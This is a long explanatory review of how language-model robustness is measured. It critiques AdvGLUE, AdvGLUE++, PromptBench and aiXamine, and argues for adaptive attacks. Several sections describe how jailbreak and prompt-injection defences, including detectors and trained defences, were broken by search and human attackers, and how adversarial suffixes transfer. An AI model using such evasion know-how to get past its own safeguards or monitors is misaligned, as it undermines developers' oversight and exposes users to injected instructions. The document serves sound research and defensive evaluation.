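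Wang and colleagues also define the success rate on AdvGLUE++ as one minus accuracy, so every item that GPT-4 gets wrong counts as a success, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. GPT-4 was wrong on 12.4% of the originals behind AdvGLUE. If ordinary errors were equally common in both sets, they could explain more than half of the 19.79% success rate on the old word-level items, but only about a third or less of the rates on the new ones. Removing them would then strengthen the case for newer surrogates.

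But they may not be equally common. A weak surrogate is easiest to fool on sentences that are already difficult or ambiguous, and GPT-4 may struggle with those too. Checking this would require GPT-4's accuracy on the unaltered version of each AdvGLUE++ item. Wang and colleagues report drops of 31.97, 28.61 and 24.26 points from clean accuracy, but all three imply a clean accuracy of 87.6%, which is GPT-4's score on the original sentences used to build AdvGLUE. They appear to have reused that score, so the drops don't show how well GPT-4 handles the unaltered AdvGLUE++ sentences.

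The most important difference between AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ is in how their examples were checked. Wang and colleagues paid people to check AdvGLUE's word-level examples. The appendix on AdvGLUE++ counts the items and describes the attacks but doesn't mention any human check, so some of GPT-4's "errors" may be correct answers to mislabeled items. The appendix also doesn't mention AdvGLUE's 15% limit on the share of words an attack could change.

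AdvGLUE, however, kept only examples that fooled all three surrogates, which should have made them more likely to transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues describe no comparable filter for AdvGLUE++, yet its examples fooled GPT-4 more often. A cleaner test would also run the 2023 procedure on BERT, with the same source sentences and no filtering, and test GPT-4 on the resulting examples. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the doubling comes from better surrogates and how much from looser checking.

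The scores for smaller models are another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues ran six open models with about 7 billion parameters on the new set. Alpaca scored 46.43% overall, slightly better than Falcon, MPT and RedPajama, even though the attacks had targeted Alpaca but not the other three. On duplicate questions, GPT-4 scored 46.25%, behind GPT-3.5 and three of the small models, though it seems unlikely that those small models were really harder to fool.

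### Changing the instruction instead

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), better known as PromptBench, also applied the old attacks to newer models, but altered the instruction instead of the sample. When a chat model is asked to label a review as positive or negative, the request is the instruction and the review that follows is the sample.

For an instruction $P$ and a dataset $D$ of samples $x$ with correct answers $y$, the attack looks for a single alteration $\delta$, from a set of allowed alterations $C$, that does the most damage over the whole dataset:

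$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $L$ is a loss, which is larger when the answer is worse. An altered instruction can make thousands of answers wrong, rather than just the one affected by an adversarial sample. Altering the instruction also leaves the review unchanged, so the recorded answer remains correct as long as the instruction still describes the same task. In a small human study, at least 85% of participants found the altered instructions acceptable.

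Zhu and colleagues altered instructions in seven ways. Four came from word and typo attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger. Two added irrelevant text to the end, and the last used instructions translated into English from six other languages. This produced 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets, covering sentiment, entailment, translation and mathematics. On average, models lost 33% of their original score under BERT-ATTACK and 31% under TextFooler, but only 11–12% when irrelevant text was added. Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average loss from about a third to about a fifth.

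| Model | Average share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 69% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 18% |
| Flan-T5-large | 13% |
| UL2 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 8% |

The last two rows both show an 8% loss, but they measure different things. Zhu and colleagues attacked UL2 directly, but they tested GPT-4 on instructions they had made to attack ChatGPT, because attacking a single instruction took about 100 passes over a dataset, which was too expensive with GPT-4. GPT-4 might have lost considerably more under a direct attack. PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* lists both figures in the same column without marking the difference.

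### AdvGLUE++ on models from 2025 and 2026

AdvGLUE++ has become a standard test. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) includes it and PromptBench among the main benchmarks for adversarial robustness. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) used it to test models with 14 million and 410 million parameters, far smaller than any of the surrogates.

The widest use of these test sets is on aiXamine, a testing platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 50 models, and *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) covered 121. The platform's adversarial robustness score averages a model's results on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, which have five tasks each. Its labels for some commercial models are misleading. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, so the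 scores don't cover those companies' strongest models. The averages below come from the published task scores.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | RTE only, AdvGLUE | RTE only, AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 77.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 | 43.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 88.9 | 45.7 |
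| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 90.1 | 46.7 |

AdvGLUE++, the rebuilt set, is still harder than AdvGLUE. All 20 models with published task scores did worse on it, and the best scored below 70%, so the rebuild has worked if the aim was a test that models wouldn't quickly master.

Some of this difficulty probably doesn't reflect a lack of robustness. RTE has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of the items right. The 20 models scored 42–58% on the RTE items in AdvGLUE++, little better than the 45–52% GPT-4 scored more than two years earlier, in 2023. Yet the same 20 models scored 78–96% on AdvGLUE's RTE items. On MNLI, which has three answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.6%, worse than guessing, while a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 60.2%. All 20 models also found the new sentiment items easier than the old ones, as GPT-4 had. Wrong labels could produce some of these patterns,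 and so could differences in how models interpret the task description.

aiXamine's scoring makes it difficult to tell. According to the platform's notes on duplicate questions, aiXamine's *QQP*, the score is simply the fraction of altered items that the model labels correctly. Unlike *Decomposed Trust*, aiXamine doesn't compare this with accuracy on clean items, so a model that is bad at the task looks the same as one that is easy to fool.

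This matters for the most dramatic finding of the 2026 paper. Llama 3.1 8B had an adversarial robustness score of 56.9, but a version trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek's larger R1 model scored 2.6. Deniz and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in robustness, arguing that the imitation training made the model so certain of its answers that small changes in the input could flip them. They also found that its internal representations of 50 adversarial prompts had almost nothing in common with the original model's. But four of the five tasks have two possible answers and the other has three, so random guessing would score about 47. Small changes to the text are unlikely to make a model choose wrongly almost every time. It seems more likely that the model often failed to give a recognisable answer, and its accuracy on the unaltered items would help to test this.

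### The new set gets old too

AdvGLUE was 16 months old when OpenAI released GPT-4, and AdvGLUE++ was more than two years old when aiXamine ran it on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The AdvGLUE++ examples came from attacks on models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which are now as outdated as BERT was when GPT-4 came out. Gemini's 68.9% might therefore mean that it resists changed words fairly well, or that it has little in common with those older models. aiXamine describes the test as a guide to how a model might behave when "targeted by advanced adversaries", but the test contains no attacks made against the models in the table above.

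Wang and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for newer models, and pointed out that they could generate more AdvGLUE++ items automatically. They planned to keep new items private so that developers couldn't train on them. But the set in use is still the old one. aiXamine's version has 38,054 items, exactly the 2023 total without the second part of MNLI, and those items have been public since 2023. PromptBench's leaderboard hasn't been updated either, and its six models all date from 2023 or earlier.

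Rebuilding the set more often would help, but each new version needs new attacks and human checks. Scores from different versions also can't be compared directly, because an unchanged model may get 60% on the old version and 45% on the new one. Even a new set is less informative the more its surrogate models differ from the target, and only attacks built against the target itself are certain to avoid this mismatch.

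## The case that only adaptive attacks measure robustness

Supporters of adaptive attacks would attack the target model itself instead of rebuilding a test set with surrogate models closer to it. They treat robustness as a claim about the worst case, and a real attacker can study the model before choosing how to alter an input. A good score on inputs chosen before the model existed doesn't show how the model would perform against such an attacker.

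Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, illustrate the problem with a system that fails on one random input in a billion. An evaluator who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure:

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001$$

This system would almost always look the same as one that never fails, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. The examples in a fixed test set aren't random, because its builders also searched for failures. But they searched for them in another model, and the target may not fail on the same examples.

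Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption known in computer security as Kerckhoffs' principle. Designers can keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system, but they shouldn't rely on hiding the design. Carlini and colleagues conclude that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient", and that testing against them is "of very limited utility".

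### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use the word "adaptive" in two ways. Some mean that the target's responses guide the attack's search, as BERT's probabilities guide TextFooler. Others mean that someone designed the attack around a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the second meaning and requires the attacker to start from a complete description of the defence. Running TextFooler unchanged on a defended model is adaptive only in the first sense.

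An experiment by Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, shows why the difference matters. They trained a DeBERTa model to classify film reviews, and TextFooler cut its accuracy from 88.96% to 17.82%. They then changed only how the model turned its raw scores $l_c$ into probabilities, by dividing each score by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

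$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

Dividing the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which one is highest, so the model gave every input the same label as before, and its robust accuracy can't have changed. But with a small $T$, its average confidence rose from 97% to almost 100%, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 54.35%.

In the earlier walk-through, which used invented probabilities, deleting "estranged" lowered the probability of "negative" from 97% to 62%, so TextFooler started with that word. With a temperature of 0.01, both probabilities would be so close to 1 that a computer would round them to exactly 1. Every word would then get an importance score of zero, and TextFooler couldn't identify promising words or synonyms.

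Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues corrected the model's confidence before attacking it. They also found that some training methods cause extreme overconfidence by accident. A model trained with one such method scored 56.54% under TextFooler, which its designers could easily have mistaken for real progress.

Rescaling defeats a search that depends on the target's probabilities, but the original and rescaled models would have scored the same on a fixed test set because they always assigned the same labels.

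### How the argument developed in image classification

The case for adaptive attacks comes mainly from a series of failed defences for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors meant to spot adversarial images so that a system can reject them. They first used a strong general attack that was not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed. They then designed an attack for each detector. Against these attacks, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

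One detector was a second neural network that caught 98% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with an extra class for "adversarial". Call the combined function $G$. For each digit, $G$ keeps the classifier's own score $s_i(x)$. The extra class gets a score that depends on the detector's output $d(x)$, which is positive when the detector flags the image:

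$$s_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + d(x)\big)\,\max_i s_i(x)$$

$G$ gives its highest score to the extra class if the detector flags an image, and otherwise to the digit the classifier would have chosen. An image that $G$ assigns to the wrong digit has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. A standard attack on $G$ succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool the unprotected classifier.

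The same approach mostly failed against a detector that randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether its predictions still agree, which caught 60% of the adversarial images. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, they would have reported that the detector held up fairly well against an adaptive attack. They worked out why the search was failing, wrote a different objective, and succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only one of the ten defences they hadn't completely broken, because the attack needed much larger changes to the images. The changes to colour photographs were about five times larger, though still invisible to people.

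Athalye and colleagues identified a common reason for defences to look stronger than they are. Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless, so that these attacks fail even though adversarial images still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

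One of the six, called thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the jumps to calculate gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone had 47% accuracy, so the encoding made the model less robust.

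In the designers' own tests, examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples, so a direct attack that lowers accuracy less must be missing effective examples. Even an evaluator who trusts only adaptive attacks can therefore use stored examples to check whether an attack is too weak.

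The two defences that didn't hide gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower their accuracy below what the designers had claimed. This shows that adaptive attacks don't break every defence, and a defence that withstands them has better evidence of robustness.

By 2020 nearly all papers on new defences included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they selected, even though the designers of almost all had tried adaptive attacks. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' attempts and used only well-known tools.

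No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, which led Tramèr and colleagues to conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that builds attacks from reusable parts. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs. So people can automate much of the work, though the program can only combine parts that someone has given it.

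### What an adaptive evaluation requires

An adaptive evaluation starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a sentiment classifier, it might describe an attacker who wants to flip a review's label, can see the model's probabilities, and can replace up to 15% of the words with synonyms. Without such limits, anyone could flip the label by replacing the whole review. The evaluator has to stay within the limits, since an attack that changes half the words doesn't refute a claim that the classifier is robust when at most 15% are replaced.

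The evaluator then needs a search objective that covers every part of the system that could stop the attack, as $G$ does for a classifier and its detector. The objective also has to be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that some designers had used objectives so poorly matched to attack success that even a perfect search could have failed.

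Tuning a published attack matters because researchers chose its default settings while working on earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues recommend adjusting those settings, trying several quite different attacks, and asking why the defence might be stopping each one. For example, if the gradient is unreliable, a search that uses only the model's outputs may work better.

The evaluator should also keep raising the search budget until extra effort stops helping. Athalye and colleagues object to limiting attackers to fewer than several thousand steps. They argue that a defence doesn't make a model more robust if it only slows each attack from one second to ten. To check that an attack works, they suggest removing the limit on how much it can change the input. Any classifier should then fail on every input, so an attack that still sometimes fails isn't working properly. For text, this would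 mean letting the search replace any word with any other.

Finally, the evaluator should pool the results of several attacks, as RobustBench does, and count the model as robust on an input only if it withstands all of them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and found that some of them failed badly on particular classifiers but at least one always worked well.

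### Twelve defences of language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to language models. Its fourteen authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it also appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluation had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Developers mostly tested new defences on stored lists of old attacks or ran general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

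The twelve defences they tested address two problems. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is especially dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send messages or change files. These experiments count an attack as successful if it produces a forbidden answer or action, whereas AdvGLUE counts wrong labels.

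Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. All four repeatedly propose a text, see how the defended system responds, and use the result to improve the next attempt:

- **Gradient-based search** uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes. Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable for text and tried it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking language model on its own successes and failures.
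- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of promising attempts and asks a language model to improve them, with a budget of 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the highest success rate an automated search achieved against each defence. For the first two defences, the four detectors and MELON, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

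| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 96% |
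| Protect AI | adds a detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | adds a detector | 94% |
| PIGuard | adds a detector | 71% |
| Model Armor | adds a detector | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | checks for signs of injection with a secret key | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | runs the model again on a different task and compares its actions | 89% |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their designers' reports. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2%, for example, and Data Sentinel was reported to miss almost no attacks. PIGuard did best in the table, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

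Nasr and colleagues tested two kinds of adaptation against the MELON defense on Llama 3.3 70B. A search guided only by the system's responses succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the search was also given a full description of MELON.

### Stored attacks and searched attacks

Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that comes with its own stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared one of these attacks, a standard template, with the evolutionary search on a subset of 80 scenarios. The table shows the results for four models without added defences, although one of them, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama trained to resist injections.

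| Model | Stored template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The search showed that GPT-5 Mini was vulnerable in three-quarters of the scenarios, though it was still harder to attack than the other models. Someone who had tried only the template would have concluded that it was immune.

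However, this comparison exaggerates the effect of adaptation alone. The template is a single text, while the search could make up to 800 attempts and needed only one to succeed. A fairer comparison would test each model on hundreds of different stored attacks and count a scenario as broken if any succeeded. The low query counts for Gemini and Llama suggest that the search didn't need its full budget, but they don't show how well a large and varied fixed set would have done.

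Nasr and colleagues also write that defences based on prompting made models no more robust, but one such defence, Spotlighting, reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be luck, because they ran the search only once per scenario and say that its results vary a lot between runs. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

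The human attackers showed that even the search underestimated the risk. Across the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison is unfair because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. But an evaluator who relied on the search alone would have wrongly recorded nine of these scenarios as safe.

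Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios because the planted text can't change the plan. They add that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places CaMeL in a wider group of defences that enforce fixed rules outside the model, and notes that several of them reportedly almost eliminate attacks on AgentDojo. The twelve failures are therefore good evidence about defences that depend on a model or detector to recognise an attack, but they don't show that every kind of defence fails.

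### Designing the search around the defence

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result on a smaller scale. Using 100 simulated prompt injections, they tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, and the six that suited it on an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With no defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The best defence lowered the Vicuna figure to 12%, but adaptive attacks with full access to the models succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence tested on each agent.

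Part of this increase is unrelated to the defences, because the ordinary injections were plain instructions, while the adaptive attacks added text that a program had optimised to control the agent. To separate the effect of optimising the text from the effect of adapting it to a defence, Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defences with text optimised against the undefended agent. One of these defences filters out text that looks like gibberish, and the other paraphrases incoming text before the agent reads it.

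| Defence | Agent | Search that ignored the defence | Search designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Gibberish filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

Both searches used the agent's own model, so the difference comes from the second search taking the defence into account. Paraphrasing on the Llama agent would have looked very effective against the first search alone, even though that search was much more sophisticated than a list of stored attacks. Zhan and colleagues attacked each defence separately, so these results don't show how well several defences would work together.

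### From failed defences to undefended models

These experiments make a strong case against judging a defence by its score on stored attacks. They don't by themselves show that AdvGLUE scores are uninformative for ordinary models. Designers of defences usually know the standard attacks, and Nasr and colleagues point out that many use examples of them during development, so their defences can end up blocking those attacks and little else. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI didn't design GPT-4 to withstand AdvGLUE's typos and synonyms, so there is less reason to expect its score to be misleading in the same way.

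Dismissing the scores of undefended models requires the further premise that newer models resist old examples but not new ones. This could happen unintentionally if developers included public test items in the training data, or if a new model has different weaknesses from the old surrogates. In 2019, for example, BERT resisted most film reviews altered to fool other networks but few of those altered to fool BERT itself. But a model that understands language better might resist both old and new alterations.

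GPT-5 Mini's results on AgentDojo fit the premise, since the stored template never worked and the search usually did. But OpenAI may have trained the model to resist well-known injections, in which case it isn't really undefended. Prompt injection also lets an attacker plant almost any text, while TextFooler, one of the word-substitution attacks in AdvGLUE, has to preserve the meaning of a review. A new search may therefore have less to gain over old examples when it can only substitute words.

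Gemini and Llama fit the premise less well. The template worked on them about a third of the time, so a fixed test was enough to show they were vulnerable, though it greatly understated how vulnerable. The order of the four models on the fixed test was also consistent with the search results, but four models and one template are far too few to settle whether fixed tests rank models correctly.

Even if the premise is true, low scores on a fixed set are still informative, because a model that fails on valid old examples isn't robust to them. The premise makes high scores weaker evidence of robustness, especially when someone uses them to argue that a model is safe from attackers who can query it. Testing the premise for word substitutions requires running the old examples on newer models and then attacking those same models.

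## Whether examples made against old models still fool new ones

Whether old examples still fool newer models depends on how well they transfer, which researchers have measured for many pairs of models.

### Why examples transfer at all

Models that learn from similar data for similar purposes tend to give similar answers, including similar wrong ones. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make this precise with two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its representation, and combines them using weights $w$. The second scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and has weights that undo the scrambling:

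$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^T w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = f(x)$$

Changing the input has the same effect on both networks, so every attack on the input transfers. If an attacker instead adds a change $\delta$ to the first network's representation, that network's output shifts by $w\cdot\delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ to the second network's representation shifts its output by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, this second shift is as likely to help the network as to harm it. With a representation of 4,096 numbers, the strongest attack on the first network would on average shift the second network's output by only about 1.2% as much.

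Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Images altered to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often, while changes to the internal layers transferred much worse. On language models, they optimised 80 artificial word vectors that no typed text could produce, and these almost never worked on a second model, even one that used vectors of the same length. Adversarial text did transfer, but unevenly. When they searched for it on two models that accept both images and words, then tried it on 14 others, the success rate of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%.

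The attacks used to build AdvGLUE change the text itself, so their examples can transfer to other models. But the proof assumes two models that answer every input identically, which BERT and GPT-4 don't. The proof shows why transfer is possible but doesn't predict how often it will happen.

### What makes transfer fade

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured transfer between 63 classifiers, ranging from small recurrent and convolutional networks to BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They attacked each model by swapping in synonyms, then gave 500 of the successful examples to the other models. The table shows how often one attack's examples transferred on AG News, a collection of news stories that models sort by topic.

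| Surrogate | Recurrent target | Convolutional target | BERT-type target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional (CNN) | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer than half of the examples transferred, even between models in the same family. More than a third of the examples made against BERT-type models fooled older designs, but fewer than 20% transferred in the other direction.

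Yuan and colleagues then varied one model feature at a time. As a baseline, they used the transfer rate between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The most important feature was tokenisation, which is whether a model splits text into words, pieces of words or single characters. On AG News, a mismatch in tokenisation lowered the rate by 29 points, compared with 20 for a different architecture, 9 for different word embeddings and 7 for a different number of layers. The four features ranked in the same order under a second attack, but all the effects were under 5 points.

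Some examples fooled all 63 models. In one story about tax cuts, changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President" to "Chairman" before Bush's name was enough. All the models had learned the task from the same labelled stories, and Yuan and colleagues attribute such shared failures partly to biases in that data. A chat model that sorts news by following an instruction may not have learned the same shortcuts, which is another reason to expect old examples to fool it less often.

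Very different models can still share weaknesses. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) found that phrases generated to fool a recurrent network also cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14–51%. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested language models that classify network traffic. Examples made against logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, fooled them 50.5% of the time, about as often as examples made against a much more complex surrogate. These rates may not carry over to prose such as film reviews, but they make it risky to assume that an outdated surrogate is useless.

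### Old examples on successive GPT and LLaMA versions

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same stored examples kept fooling a model as developers released new versions. The May 2024 version of the paper covers three releases of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4 and several generations of Meta's LLaMA. They took altered test questions from AdvGLUE, whose builders had kept most machine-made examples only if they fooled three BERT-type surrogate models. They took altered instructions from PromptBench, whose surrogates included T5 and UL2. Each prompt contained an altered question, an altered instruction or both, with or without three solved examples.

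Liu and colleagues report what share of its clean accuracy each model lost, and conclude that new versions weren't consistently more robust. The table shows GPT-3.5's losses in the setup closest to an ordinary AdvGLUE test, where the team altered only the question and gave the model no solved examples.

| Task | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 28.0% |
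| MNLI | 6.3% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| QQP | 2.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| RTE | 19.8% | 21.1% | 20.3% |
| QNLI | 14.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |

The November version lost more than the June version on four of the five tasks. By January the losses had fallen on all five, but they were still above the June level on MNLI and RTE.

The paper's most prominent example is the January version on SST-2, whose accuracy fell from 0.583 on clean inputs to 0.264 on adversarial ones. This seems to be the result of altering both the instruction and the question. With only the question altered, the 28% loss implies an accuracy of about 0.42. (Liu and colleagues elsewhere appear to give this version's clean accuracy as 0.742, but the losses they report fit 0.583 much better.)

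SST-2 has only two answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. The model's clean score of 0.583 was barely above that, even though the June version had scored 0.874. The November version scored 0.189 on clean inputs, far below guessing. A capable model is unlikely to get sentiment backwards that often, so many of its replies probably didn't match either expected label. If altered instructions cause more such replies, part of the fall to 0.264 comes from the model not keeping to the answer format, and the example is weak evidence about whether adversarial wording misled it.

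The prompts with solved examples help separate the two problems. When the prompt included three correctly formatted answers, the June and January versions lost only about 1% of their SST-2 accuracy to an altered instruction, down from 37% and 26% respectively. They still lost 36% and 37% to altered questions. So, apart from any formatting problems, the old AdvGLUE sentences were much harder for GPT-3.5 than ordinary ones.

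Other results look less reliable. On RTE with solved examples, the June and January versions both lost exactly 19.7% in all four conditions that altered the questions, and nothing in the three that altered only other parts of the prompt. A model that gave every item the same label would produce this pattern if the clean and altered sets contained different proportions of each answer, and the 19.7% loss would then not measure robustness.

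The newest version of GPT-4 did worst on most tasks, but it was also worse on clean inputs. On MNLI with solved examples, the April 2024 version scored 0.685 on clean inputs and 0.652 with an altered instruction, while the June 2023 version scored 0.871 and 0.877. Most of the gap between the versions was there before the attack. Some LLaMA models scored higher on altered questions than on clean ones, and Liu and colleagues note that these models' answers sometimes had the right meaning without matching the expected label.

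Examples selected in 2021 with the help of BERT-type models therefore still caused errors in early 2024. It is much harder to tell from these scores whether the newer models had become more robust, because clean accuracy and answer format also changed between versions.

### The claim that suffixes transfer universally

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find short nonsense suffixes that make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. They reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial ones, which led many researchers to regard the suffixes as universal.

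Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They repeated the search three times on each of three groups of surrogates from the original work, and measured how much each suffix increased the share of requests that a model answered harmfully. The average increase was zero for Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and one version of Starling. Suffixes found on Llama 2 7B didn't work even on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they note that OpenAI may have patched its models against the published attack. In the journal version, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) call the transfer "poor and inconsistent".

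The most resistant models had all received preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. They also held up well when Meade and colleagues attacked them directly. Suffixes optimised against Llama 2 13B increased its harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Weak transfer to these models therefore seems to reflect some real resistance, at least to this kind of search. But Nasr and colleagues later found such searches unreliable on text, so a better attack might have done more damage.

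The method of scoring answers also affects the apparent transfer rate. Zou and colleagues checked replies for particular strings, while Meade and colleagues used a model trained to recognise harmful content. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) warns that weak judges greatly overstate transfer. It also finds that attacks transfer more often when they are stronger and when the two models have more similar internal representations.

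Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what predicts whether a suffix transfers. On each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes transferred more often when the request alone activated this direction weakly, and when the suffix pushed the activity strongly the opposite way. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied by model. Similarity between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

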